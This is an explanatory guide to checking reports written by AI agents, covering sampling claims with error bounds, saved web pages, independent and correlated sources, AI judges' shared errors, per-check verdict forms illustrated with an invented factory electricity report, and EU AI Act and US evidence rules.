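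An organisation can test checking software by planting errors in its own reports. *ScientistCrew* (2026) used planted errors that pointed citations at the wrong papers or widened claims beyond their evidence, for example by extending a result on one data set to two. The software found every planted error in all three runs, with no false alarms on untouched citations and two on untouched claims. Failure to find planted errors is a good reason to reject checking software, but a perfect score is less informative, for the same reason as in Basu's tests.

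### Sampling a report with too many claims

Suppose a report contains 340 claims and there is time to check 100. The checker should first pick out the claims that would change the conclusion if they were false. If the water report concludes that the water is safe, these include the average lead level and the legal limit, but not the year the laboratory opened. If there are 40 such claims, the checker tests all of them and 60 of the other 300, chosen at random.

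People are bad at choosing at random, so software should pick the sample. For its audit, *ATTRICITE* sorted the examples by a hash of each one's identifier and a fixed seed. A checker can do the same by numbering the claims, hashing each number together with the seed, sorting the hashes and taking the first 60, and anyone can then repeat the draw. Someone other than the report's author should choose the seed after the report is final, because an author could try different seeds until the sample missed the weak claims.

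If none of the 60 shows an error, the 95 per cent upper bound on the error rate is the rate p at which a clean sample would have only a 5 per cent chance:

```
(1 − p)^60 = 0.05
p = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 0.049
```

With 60 clean claims, the bound is therefore about 5 per cent. When a check finds no errors, the bound is roughly 3 divided by the sample size, so a bound of 1 per cent needs about 300 clean claims. With only 20, the bound is about 14 per cent. A single error among the 60 raises it from 4.9 to 7.7 per cent.

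The calculation assumes a very large pool of claims. In a pool of 300, the sample covers a fifth of the claims, so finding no errors in it gives a slightly tighter bound of 13 wrong claims, or 4.3 per cent.

It also assumes that every claim in the pool had the same chance of selection, and that the checker drew claims individually, not in groups. Picking three pages at random and checking all 20 claims on each could still give every claim the same chance, but errors cluster, so those 60 claims are weaker evidence than 60 drawn separately, and the 5 per cent bound no longer holds. For example, one misread article may have produced six false claims on a page that the checker never opened. Claims missing from the list had no chance of selection, so the bound doesn't cover them. The checker also has to fix the sample size in advance, and can't discard the sample and draw another after finding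 an error.

Finally, the calculation assumes the checker recognises every error. If the checker catches only 87.5 per cent of them, as GANDR's software did, the bound rises from 4.9 to 5.6 per cent.

Samples of citations from agents' reports will often include some that don't support their claims. At the rate Jeong's first judge found, a sample of 60 would include nine or ten. Correcting only those would leave about 38 more among the 240 unchecked citations, so it is better to check the rest or return the report.

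### Saved copies of web pages

Onweller and colleagues warn that web pages can disappear, move behind access restrictions or change their content, so a checker who opens a cited page later may not see what the agent read. As with a query to a live database, the runtime should save the response when the agent receives it, along with the address, the time and a hash. Jeong released a store of saved tool responses for the same reason.

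The runtime should save both the whole page and the extract the model received. Search tools often return only a short extract, and Hirsch and colleagues found that 3.8 per cent of extracts in one system and 6.4 per cent in another had lost necessary context. With both copies, a checker can tell whether the model misread the page or never received the necessary context.

Comparing the saved page with the current one gives four possible results:

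| Saved copy supports the claim | Current page supports it | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Accept the citation as supported. |
| Yes | No | Find out why the page changed. If the publisher corrected an error, correct the report too. |
| No | Yes | Record that the claim had no support when the agent wrote it, and cite the new version with its date. |
| No | No | Replace the source or remove the claim. |

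Two saved copies of a web page may have different hashes only because an advertisement or visitor counter changed, so it is better to compare the relevant passages. If the report's author supplied the copy, the checker should also confirm it against a tool receipt or an outside archive, since the author could have edited it.

If nobody saved the page, a public archive such as the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine may have copies from before and after the agent's visit. If the passage is the same in both, the agent probably saw it too. If it differs, the checker can't tell which version the agent read without more evidence, such as a quotation in the log. If no copy survives, the checker should record that the citation can't be checked, and if the conclusion depends on the claim, the claim needs another source.

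## Testing facts against independent data

A source can support a sentence word for word and still be wrong. If the water report correctly quotes an average of 4 micrograms per litre from the laboratory's spreadsheet, the checker still needs other evidence about the water to check that figure. That evidence should come from an independent source, meaning one whose errors don't share a cause with the report's.

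### What makes a source independent

Two sources help only so far as they would not be wrong together. Claveau and Grenier, in *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, describe sources as independent in this sense if most of the reasons why one might be unreliable don't apply to the other. A checker can therefore list the ways a claim could be wrong and ask which of them would also affect the second source. Three kinds of shared cause are worth looking for:

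| Sources should differ in | How this can fail |
|---|---|
| Origin | Two newspapers give the average as 4, but both took the figure from the utility's press release. |
| Method | Two laboratories collect their own samples, but both run the tap for several minutes first. This flushes out water that has been standing in lead pipes, so both results are too low. |
| Interest | Two consultants use different samples and methods, but the utility pays both. Each has a reason to settle doubtful choices in favour of a low figure. |

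Whether a source is independent depends on the claim being checked. The laboratory's spreadsheet is good for checking whether the agent copied a number correctly, because a copying error by the agent would not change the spreadsheet. It can't reveal a fault in the laboratory's instrument.

Independence also comes in degrees. Landes (2020), in *The variety of evidence thesis and its independence of degrees of independence*, gives the examples of witnesses who stood next to each other and instruments that share a component. Landes also notes that timing something with two clocks gives more varied evidence than timing it twice with one, provided the clocks are equally good. A second clock that keeps poor time may add very little.

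More varied evidence sometimes supports a claim less strongly, even when the sources are equally good. In the models that Claveau and Grenier studied, two favourable reports always confirmed a claim more strongly when their sources had separate causes of error than when they shared them. But testing two different consequences of the claim sometimes gave weaker support than testing one consequence twice. For example, a checker might learn more from a second test of the tap water than from a test of residents' blood, which could contain lead from old paint.

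### How much agreement is worth

Suppose a checker thinks the claim "the average is below 10" is as likely to be true as false, which makes the odds 1 to 1. A source affirms such claims 90 per cent of the time when they are true and 20 per cent of the time when they are false. Its affirmation is therefore 0.9 / 0.2 = 4.5 times as likely if the claim is true, so the checker multiplies the odds by 4.5:

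```
one source:                   4.5                       4.5 / 5.5   = 82%
three independent sources:    4.5 × 4.5 × 4.5 = 91.1    91.1 / 92.1 = 99%
three copies of one source:   4.5                       4.5 / 5.5   = 82%
```

The copies add nothing because they would repeat the original whether it was right or wrong.

The same arithmetic shows why counting votes can mislead. This source denies a true claim 10 per cent of the time and a false one 80 per cent of the time, so a denial divides the odds that the claim is true by eight. If two such sources affirm the claim and a third denies it, all independently, the probability that it is true is 72 per cent, lower than after a single affirmation.

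The result also depends on the starting odds. If the checker had initially given the claim only a 10 per cent chance of being true, one affirmation would raise that to 33 per cent and three independent ones to 91 per cent.

### Partial dependence

A checker often can't tell whether three articles contain separate reporting or copy the same original. The probability that the claim is true then lies between 82 and 99 per cent:

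| Chance that all three share one original | Probability that the claim is true |
|---|---|
| 0% | 98.9% |
| 10% | 96.5% |
| 25% | 93.2% |
| 50% | 88.7% |
| 100% | 81.8% |

Even a 10 per cent chance of copying more than triples the probability that the claim is false, from 1.1 to 3.5 per cent.

Sources can also be partly dependent without copying. Three tests at one laboratory share its instrument, but a different technician may handle each sample. If the errors follow the usual bell curve and every pair of tests has the same correlation ρ, then k tests are worth this many independent ones:

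```
k / (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)
```

Three tests with a correlation of 0.3 are worth about 1.9 independent tests. The value is a little lower for yes-or-no reports. In *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) calculated the value for three agreeing reports from one source, each right 65 per cent of the time. The three are worth 1.7 independent reports at a correlation of 0.3, 1.27 at 0.6 and exactly 1 when they are copies.

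Counting a group of related reports as one therefore wastes evidence unless they are copies. Shao and colleagues told language models to count each source once, in cases where reports from the same source made independent errors. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the instruction exactly, which moved their estimates further from the correct probability.

### Copies of one news story

News stories are a common source of false agreement. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) examined 200,000 English-language articles published between 2017 and 2019 and found that 18.9 per cent closely matched an article from another outlet. The true share is probably higher, because the sample contained only about 28 per cent of the collection and so missed many matching articles.

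Software can merge such copies before counting sources. Maxwell's epistemic-guard does this mainly by comparing short runs of words. The sentence "lead levels fell last year", for example, contains two four-word runs, "lead levels fell last" and "levels fell last year". If two pages share enough runs, the software treats them as one source, even if they are on different websites. But replacing "fell" with "dropped" changes both runs, so modest rewording can hide a copy.

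Maxwell measured this with 50 groups of copied stories at each level of editing:

| Change to the copies | Groups merged into one source |
|---|---|
| New dateline or footer | 100% |
| Light edits, about 15% | 100% |
| Rewording, about 30% | 40% |
| Restructured clauses, about 45% | 0% |
| Full rewrite, over 80% | 0% |

Metales and colleagues got a similar result with a different program. It recognised 92 per cent of reprints that the researchers had shortened and lightly edited, but none of the 200 articles that each of three language models had rewritten. A model can produce such a rewrite in seconds, so counting distinct web addresses is unsafe even after software has removed the obvious copies.

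AI models that judge claims can make the same mistake. In another experiment, Metales and colleagues showed models false claims about invented people. With one news report as evidence, phi4, a small model from Microsoft, accepted 21 per cent of the claims. With three identical reports under different outlets' names, it accepted 90 per cent. Llama 3.2's acceptance rate rose from 6 to 71 per cent. A note explaining that all three were reprints of one story made no significant difference to either model, but Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted none of the claims once it had the note.

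Research papers can also share an origin. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a test in which GPT-5.5 received a second analysis of EMPA-KIDNEY, a kidney disease trial, and counted it as independent support in all five attempts. The model could recognise the shared trial when asked separately. Telling it about the connection corrected the error, but the same information didn't help a Qwen model. Five attempts are too few to estimate a rate, but the result is a good reason to look up trial registration numbers before counting papers as independent support.

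The safest method is to trace each account back to whoever observed or measured the fact. Agency credits, common owners and identical quotations all help. Of 150 matching pairs that Metales and colleagues classified, 52 came from a news agency and 40 from outlets with the same owner. (Another 27 were false matches, caused by shared text such as login notices.)

*Data Fusion* (2015), which covers ways to settle conflicts between databases, explains that accurate sources naturally share many true values, but many identical false values suggest copying. If two lists of water-testing sites contain the same three misspelled street names, one list probably came from the other.

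### What a second AI model's approval is worth

Asking another AI model to check a report is quick, but models from different companies often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for random choice. Models from the same company agreed more often on wrong answers, and so did more accurate models, even those from different companies.

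Newer models show the same pattern. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, tested 15 models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of questions, but there was no way to tell from the vote which one it was.

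Forecasts appear to have the same problem, although the evidence is weaker. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 forecasting questions, and cites typical figures of 0.1 to 0.3 for people. These models are old, and the measure exaggerates shared bias, because two forecasters who answered "50 per cent" to every question would have perfectly correlated errors.

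A panel of models still provides some information. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences were related, and the most common answer among 100 people counted as correct. By the formula for correlated sources, the nine models were worth only 2.18 independent votes. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9 per cent of the time, while independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99 per cent of the time. When they disagreed, the majority was right only about 63 per cent of the time. It therefore makes sense to start with the claims that models disagree on, but not to skip the ones they agree on.

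The odds calculation shows how much a second approval adds. Suppose the first model's affirmation has raised the probability that a claim is true to 82 per cent, and a second model approves 90 per cent of true claims. If the second model approves 20 per cent of the first model's false claims, its approval raises the probability to 95 per cent. If it approves 60 per cent of them because the two models have similar weaknesses, the probability rises only to 87 per cent. An organisation can estimate how often the second model approves the first model's false claims by testing it on a sample of those claims instead of planted errors.

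Repeating the check has diminishing returns. Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, works through a case in which half the answers are correct and each check approves all the correct answers and 30 per cent of the wrong ones. The table gives the share of answers that are correct among those that pass every check:

| Number of checks | Independent checks | Checks with a correlation of 0.3 |
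|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.9% | 76.9% |
| 3 | 97.4% | 91.3% |
| 5 | 99.8% | 95.3% |
| 10 | 99.9994% | 98.2% |

Later checks help less because the wrong answers that remain are the ones this kind of checker tends to miss. If the checker always approves 10 per cent of the wrong answers, repeating the check cannot raise the share above 91 per cent. Han recommends changing the type of model or evidence instead of adding more checks.

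Running a program can show that AI judges were wrong to reject it. *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (Shu, 2026) describes a program that counts the n-digit whole numbers that start or end with 1, using the formula 18 × 10^(n−2) when n is greater than 1. Seven AI judges rejected the program by four votes to three, but it passed the tests. Anyone can confirm the two-digit case by listing the 18 numbers.

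Across 3,241 programs, the majority vote of the seven judges was right 82.4 per cent of the time. Letting a test result decide whenever the vote was four to three raised this to 85.6 per cent, and using the tests alone gave 87.6 per cent. The comparison favours the tests, because they were part of the larger set that Shu used to decide which programs were correct.

### Choosing the comparison data

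The best comparison data come from someone who could know the answer and had no need to rely on the report or its sources. For the water report, a checker might choose these:

| Claim | Comparison data | Shared error to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| "The average lead level is 4." | New samples tested with a different type of instrument | Both laboratories flushed the taps first |
| "We tested 300 homes." | Primary records, such as the courier's receipts for the sample bottles | The utility compiled the records from the same spreadsheet |
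| "The laboratory is accredited." | The accreditation body's official register | The register is out of date |
| "The pumping station has a new filter." | A visit to the station | The inspector looked at the wrong equipment |

A primary record is made at the time of an event by someone who took part in it or observed it. It is usually better than a later summary, but whoever made it may have had an interest in the result. For example, a contractor paid by the bottle might exaggerate the number of bottles it collected, whereas a courier has little reason to.

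An official register is more reliable for some facts than for others. An accreditation body decides which laboratories are accredited, so its current register is close to conclusive on accreditation. If the register also lists how many people a laboratory employs, that number may only repeat what the laboratory wrote on a form. A match with the laboratory's report would then not independently confirm it.

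Direct observation is often the easiest check. To test KPMG's claim that the Emirates robot Sara could change flights, a checker could have asked the airline for a demonstration instead of looking for a second publication. But an observation covers only what the observer saw, so finding a filter at the pumping station doesn't show that it works or that it was there in March.

### Matching the data and setting a tolerance

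Two correct figures can differ because they measure different things. Suppose the water report gives a 2025 average of 4 micrograms per litre, and the regulator's database gives 0.009 milligrams, or 9 micrograms, per litre. Both could be right if the regulator publishes the level that 90 per cent of samples don't exceed, rather than the average. Figures can also match even though they measure different things. If the database gives 4 micrograms, that figure may be for 2019, or only for homes with new pipes, in which case it doesn't confirm the report's average.

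The checker should therefore settle the details in this order:

1. Write out the claim in full, including the place, period, population, unit and type of average.
2. Choose the comparison source and the exact entry to use. Picking one of several sources after seeing their figures makes agreement too easy to find.
3. Convert the units and adjust for any known difference in definition.
4. Set the tolerance before looking up the value, as for a rerun.
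5. Look up the value, and record both figures and the difference.

For two independent measurements, a reasonable tolerance combines their margins of error. If the report's average has a margin of 0.3 and the second laboratory's has a margin of 0.4, the combined margin is:

```
√(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5
```

A second result of 4.4 would agree with the report's 4.0, but 4.9 would not. The margins must cover differences between homes as well as instrument error, because two small sets of homes could have quite different averages even if every reading were perfect.

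Some facts need a much tighter tolerance. In Basu's example, an agent reports a closing share price of $150 when an independent financial service gives $148.50. The difference is only 1 per cent, but an exchange records one official closing price, so the two figures can't both be correct for the same share, exchange and day. Before treating the mismatch as an error, the checker should rule out a different date, a different exchange or a later adjustment to the price. If the report had said "about $150", the same data would support it.

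A disagreement between two figures doesn't show which one is wrong. The checker can look for a mistake in either figure or find a third source independent of both. It also helps to check whether the difference would change the decision. If the legal limit is 10, results of 4.0 and 4.9 are both below it, but 9.8 and 10.3 fall on opposite sides, even though they agree within a tolerance of 0.5.

### Signed data feeds

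A data feed is a regularly updated series of values, such as share prices or sensor readings, that a supplier sends to other people's software. A signature on each value identifies the supplier but doesn't show that the value is correct. Similarly, a valid receipt can record a false result from a tool.

The checker also needs to know exactly what the supplier signed. If the signature covers only the number 4, someone could attach the wrong unit or place to it, or present last month's genuine value as today's. The signed data should therefore include the unit, place and date as well as the number.

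Two feeds with valid signatures can still depend on the same source. Suppose two companies sell water-quality feeds, and both buy their readings from the same laboratory. Each signs with its own key, so the feeds look separate, but a faulty sensor at the laboratory will affect both. The checker should ask each supplier where it gets its data and whether it changes the values before signing them.

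Software that combines feeds can also fail when the feeds share a source. Taking the middle value of three feeds protects against one bad value, so readings of 4, 4.1 and 40 give 4.1. But if two of the feeds get their readings from the same faulty sensor, the values become 4, 40 and 40, and the middle value is 40.

Signed feeds are still useful when a figure turns out to be wrong, because the supplier cannot plausibly blame someone who passed the data on. A checker can also store the signed values and compare them with later measurements to estimate how reliable the supplier is.

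### When no independent source exists

Sometimes only one organisation has the data. KPMG's claim that 55 per cent of chief executives ranked AI as their top investment priority came from its own survey. Articles that repeat the figure add no evidence, and a new survey would reach different people at a different time. A checker who had the original answers could test the calculation, but not whether the executives answered honestly.

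When a claim has only one source, the checker should name that source, report that the claim has no independent confirmation and state which checks were possible. For the water report, this could read: "The average of 4 comes from the utility's laboratory. We recalculated it from the laboratory's readings but found no independent measurements." The evidence wouldn't justify calling the figure either "verified" or "false".

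The author can also narrow the claim to what the evidence supports. "The utility reports an average of 4" is a claim about what the utility said, which the author can verify in its published report. This wording is honest only if the rest of the document doesn't rely on the figure being correct, as a conclusion that the water is safe would.

Consistency checks can sometimes show that an unconfirmed figure is wrong. If a report gives an average of 4 but a lowest reading of 6, at least one of those figures is wrong. Passing a check is much weaker evidence that a figure is right, because invented readings can also be consistent. When an important decision depends on the figure, it is better to pay for a new measurement or postpone the decision until someone has made one.

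## Recording a separate verdict for each check

A single "verified" badge leaves out most of the results of checking a report. If a report can go through five checks, the badge could mean that it passed any of 31 combinations of them, from a single check to all five. The badge also doesn't show which version of the report or which claims the checker tested.

### What existing marks cover

News publishers can apply to join IPTC's Verified News Publishers List, and readers can use an online tool to check whether a listed publisher signed a file. IPTC confirms that listed organisations publish journalistic news, but does not judge "the quality or truth" of what they publish. A false story signed by a listed publisher would therefore still come from a "verified" source.

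Specialists also use "verification" in more than one way. *Content provenance and authentication for trusted content with C2PA* (Hoffmann, Arcidiacono and colleagues, 2025) describes verification as a process that helps establish whether information is true, with authentication as one of its tools. It also describes C2PA's official "verifier", which checks a file's content credentials. A signed photograph could pass that check even if it has a false caption and would fail verification in the broader sense.

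Labels for AI output have the same problem. NabaOS labelled some false claims "Fully Verified", and Onweller and colleagues' "factual accuracy" measured only citation support.

These examples show that the marks cover less than their names suggest, but they don't show how many readers misunderstand them. An organisation can measure this before it adopts a badge. It could give 600 readers a report containing a figure it knows to be false, and split the readers at random into three equal groups. One group would see no mark, one a "verified" badge, and one a separate verdict for each check. All the readers would then say who published the report and whether the figure is right.

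If the badge makes readers more likely to believe the figure, they are probably treating it as evidence of accuracy. With 200 readers in each group, a gap of less than about 10 percentage points could easily be due to chance, so a test that found no difference wouldn't rule out a small effect.

### The verdict form

A more informative record has one row for each check, with seven fields:

| Field | What to enter | Too vague |
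|---|---|---|
| Check | The property tested, such as integrity | "Verification" |
| Object | The exact file and version, or the claim word for word | "The report" |
| Method | The steps, the comparison data and any tolerance | "Reviewed" |
| Result | One of the four results below | "OK" |
| Checker | A named person, or software and its version | "The team" |
| Date | The day of the check | "Autumn" |
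| Not covered | What the check could not reveal | A blank |

The four possible results of a check are "passed", "failed", "not checked" and "could not be determined". The last two need different responses. "Not checked" means that nobody ran the check, and doing so may take only twenty minutes. "Could not be determined" means that someone ran it but the evidence was inconclusive, so repeating the same check is unlikely to help. If the result is left blank, readers can't tell which of these applies and may assume the check passed.

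Factual checks need a row for each important claim. If the author changes the report, the checker should start a new form and keep the old one, since colleagues may still be using the earlier version of the report.

The form shouldn't have an overall score, because it could hide a failure on the only figure that mattered. A manager who decides to use the report despite a failure can record that decision separately, with the purpose and reasons.

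### An invented electricity report

In this invented example, a contractor's agent writes a monthly energy report for a factory. According to the report, the site used 4.2 GWh (gigawatt-hours) of electricity in October 2026, up 8 per cent from 3.9 GWh in September. An auditor, Malik, checks the report on 9 November. A colleague, Stone, returns to it on 16 November, when the utility's bill for October arrives.

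| Check | Object | Method | Result | Checker | Date | Not covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrity | Report PDF, version 1 | Compared its SHA-256 hash with the one the factory's archive recorded on 3 November | Passed | Malik | 9 Nov | Changes before 3 November |
| Authentication | Signature on the same PDF | Verified it with the contractor's certificate and checked online for revocation | Passed | Malik | 9 Nov | Who or what wrote the text |
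| Match with the record | "4.2 GWh" and "3.9 GWh" | Verified the receipt for the database query and compared the stored result with the report | Passed | Malik | 9 Nov | Whether the database is complete |
| Calculation | "up 8%" | Recalculated (4.2 − 3.9) / 3.9 = 7.7% | Passed | Malik | 9 Nov | Errors and rounding in the two inputs |
| Independent data | "4.2 GWh" in October | Compared it with the utility bill, with a tolerance of 0.1 GWh | Failed: the bill gives 4.6 | Stone | 16 Nov | Faults in the meters themselves |
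| Independent data | "3.9 GWh" in September | None | Not checked | None | None | The September bill |
| Independent data | "up 8%" | Tried to calculate the rise from the bills | Could not be determined | Stone | 16 Nov | September's true total |

On 9 November, all four of Malik's checks had passed, so a "verified" badge would have seemed reasonable. But the form for that day would have shown that nobody had yet compared the figures with independent data.

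Malik's results also make the fault easier to find. Nobody had altered the file since it reached the archive, and the contractor had signed it. The agent had correctly copied both figures from the database and done the arithmetic. The 0.4 GWh difference must therefore come from the database, the bill or a mismatch in what they cover.

Stone confirms that the bill and the query cover the same dates and site, then compares their lists of meters. The bill lists 12 meters and the database has 11. The missing meter recorded 0.4 GWh in October, which accounts for the whole difference.

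Changing 4.2 to 4.6 in the report would correct one number but leave the database incomplete, and November's report would probably be wrong too. The contractor needs to restore the meter to the database, find out when it disappeared and rerun every report since then.

The true size of the rise, claimed to be 8 per cent, depends on when the meter disappeared from the database. If the database still included it throughout September, that month's total of 3.9 GWh is correct and electricity use rose by 18 per cent, to 4.6 GWh. If the meter was already missing and also recorded 0.4 GWh in September, that month's total was 4.3 GWh and the rise was 7 per cent. Correcting only October's figure could therefore overstate the rise, so Stone asks for September's bill.

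The original percentage also has a smaller uncertainty because the database rounded both figures to one decimal place. Before rounding, the October figure could have been between 4.15 and 4.25 and the September figure between 3.85 and 3.95, so the rise in the recorded data was between about 5 and 10 per cent. "About 8 per cent" would have been a safer description even if the database had been complete.

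### Choosing which checks to run

How much to check depends on how much harm a mistake would do and how easily people could undo it. The table gives rough estimates for the electricity report, with staff time at $60 an hour. They apply only if the contractor already signs its reports and keeps receipts, because setting up those systems would cost far more than using them once.

| Check | Time | Approximate cost |
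|---|---|---|
| Compare the hash | 1 minute | $1 |
| Verify the signature and certificate | 5 minutes | $5 |
| Check the receipt and compare the figures | 15 minutes | $15 |
| Recalculate the percentage | 2 minutes | $2 |
| Compare October's figure with the bill | 20 minutes | $20 |
| Read all 12 meters on site | 8 hours | $480 |
| Install separate meters for a month | Several days | $10,000 or more |

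A check is worth its cost if:

```
chance that it finds an error × loss that finding it prevents > cost of the check
```

Suppose the factory will use the October figure to divide its energy costs between departments. A serious error would cost $2,000 in extra work, and comparing the figure with the bill has a 5 per cent chance of revealing one. The comparison is worth about $100, well above its $20 cost. Reading every meter would cost $480, which is too much for this purpose.

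If the factory will use the same figure to set the size of a ten-year supply contract that it can't cancel, an error could cost $300,000. Even a 1 per cent chance that reading the meters would reveal a mistake the bill had missed makes the reading worth $3,000. Separate meters at $10,000 would still be hard to justify. The probabilities are guesses, but reading the meters is worthwhile unless the chance of finding such a mistake is below 0.16 per cent.

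Reversibility affects the result because the loss includes only the damage that a later correction can't repair. A manager can put 4.2 GWh on an internal dashboard before the bill arrives, mark the comparison "not checked", and correct the figure a week later, but should wait for the bill before signing the supply contract. Publication can be hard to reverse. Newspapers and chatbots repeated claims from KPMG's report before the firm withdrew it.

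The hash check should usually still come first, but the best order after that depends on the purpose. If Stone only wants to know whether 4.2 is right, checking the hash and then the bill reveals the problem in 21 minutes, while running the first five checks in the table's order takes 43 minutes to reach the same failure. But the bill alone wouldn't show whether the agent, the calculation or the database was at fault, so Stone would still need the other checks to decide what to repair.

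### Marking and logging under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires some of the records and marks that a checker might use, but its duties start on different dates. Article 12 requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically. Article 50 covers transparency, including marks on AI-generated content. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed several of these duties:

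| Duty | Systems covered | Start date |
|---|---|---|
| Marking AI output, Article 50(2) | New systems | 2 August 2026 |
| Marking AI output, Article 50(2) | Systems on the market before 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Logging, Article 12 | High-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as some recruitment systems | 2 December 2027 |
| Logging, Article 12 | High-risk systems in products under Annex I, such as some medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

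The marking duty therefore applies to existing systems from 2 December 2026, a year before the first logging duty starts. Most high-risk systems already on the market when the logging duty starts must comply only if their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The contractor's agent in the example probably isn't a high-risk system, so the factory should require logs and receipts in its contract.

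Article 50(2) requires providers, the companies that supply AI systems, to mark synthetic text, images, audio and video in a form that software can detect. The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) exclude source code, messages between machines and short outputs such as data labels from this duty, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss' *EU Finalises Transparency Rules for AI-Generated Content*. Much of an agent's log may therefore have no mark.

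In June 2026 the Commission also published a voluntary code of practice, as Munch reported in *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026). About 190 organisations had signed it by the end of July. The code normally requires two kinds of machine-readable mark, but accepts one for free-form text. Text shorter than 200 tokens, or about 150 words, doesn't need a watermark, so a missing watermark in a short summary isn't evidence that a person wrote it.

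The code should also make marks easier to check. According to Paul, Weiss, providers who sign it must offer a detection tool, with free and unrestricted access for regulators, fact-checkers and researchers. By 2 February 2027 they must make their watermark detectors work together, so a checker doesn't have to try each company's tool separately.

A separate duty in Article 50(4) applies to organisations that publish AI-generated text to inform people about matters of public interest. They must disclose that AI generated the text, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. Under the guidelines, the reviewer needs relevant competence, and a spelling check or quick sign-off isn't enough. A substantive AI edit after the review removes the exemption. The code asks publishers to document their review process. A dated verdict form would help by showing what the reviewer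 checked, and a hash of the reviewed version would make later edits detectable.

### Authentication and reliability in US courts

US federal courts treat a record's origin and its reliability as separate questions. Under Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a party that offers an item needs only enough evidence to support a finding that the item is what the party claims. Rule 902(13) allows a certificate to authenticate some computer output without a witness. According to a draft note in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026), this rule "covers authenticity, but does not assure reliability".

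In the electricity example, a certificate could help establish that the 4.2 GWh figure came from the contractor's database. The factory could still argue that the database was incomplete. If the court admitted the record, the judge or jury would still decide how much weight to give it.

Rule 901(b)(9) makes the separation less clear because it lets a party authenticate output by showing that a process "produces an accurate result". *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)* discusses the objection that this wording confuses authentication with reliability. It also describes a warning in a committee memo that repealing the rule could make simpler machine-generated evidence harder to authenticate.

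Proposed Rule 707 would set a reliability test for AI output that a party offers without an expert witness. It would apply where the same conclusion from a person would count as expert testimony. In the revised draft from May 2026, the party would have to show that the evidence:

1. helps the judge or jury
2. is based on sufficient facts or data
3. comes from reliable principles and methods
4. reflects a reliable application of those methods to the case.

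The draft rule would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the AI system reliably produced the output. In exceptional circumstances, a court could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests showing a low error rate. The draft note also suggests considering what records the system keeps and whether anyone can reproduce or audit its output. The rule probably wouldn't cover an agent that only repeated a total from a database, but it might cover an agent's conclusion that a faulty cooling system caused the rise.

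Rule 707 is not in force. The advisory committee decided in May 2026 not to move it forward, and Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports that the committee above it sent the proposal back for further study in June. Before the June decision, Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version was more than three years away. The advisory committee scheduled an October symposium on whether the rule was necessary, according to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

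The committee has also drafted Rule 901(c), on evidence that may have been fabricated with generative AI, but is keeping it in reserve and has seen little need for it so far. Only 15 of 931 judges surveyed had dealt with a deepfake challenge, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026).

Draft Rule 901(c) has two stages. If the contractor claimed that the factory's 4.6 GWh bill was an AI forgery, it would first have to present enough evidence to support a finding of forgery. The factory would then have to show that the bill was more likely than not authentic. If the factory succeeded, the contractor could still dispute the meter readings on the bill.
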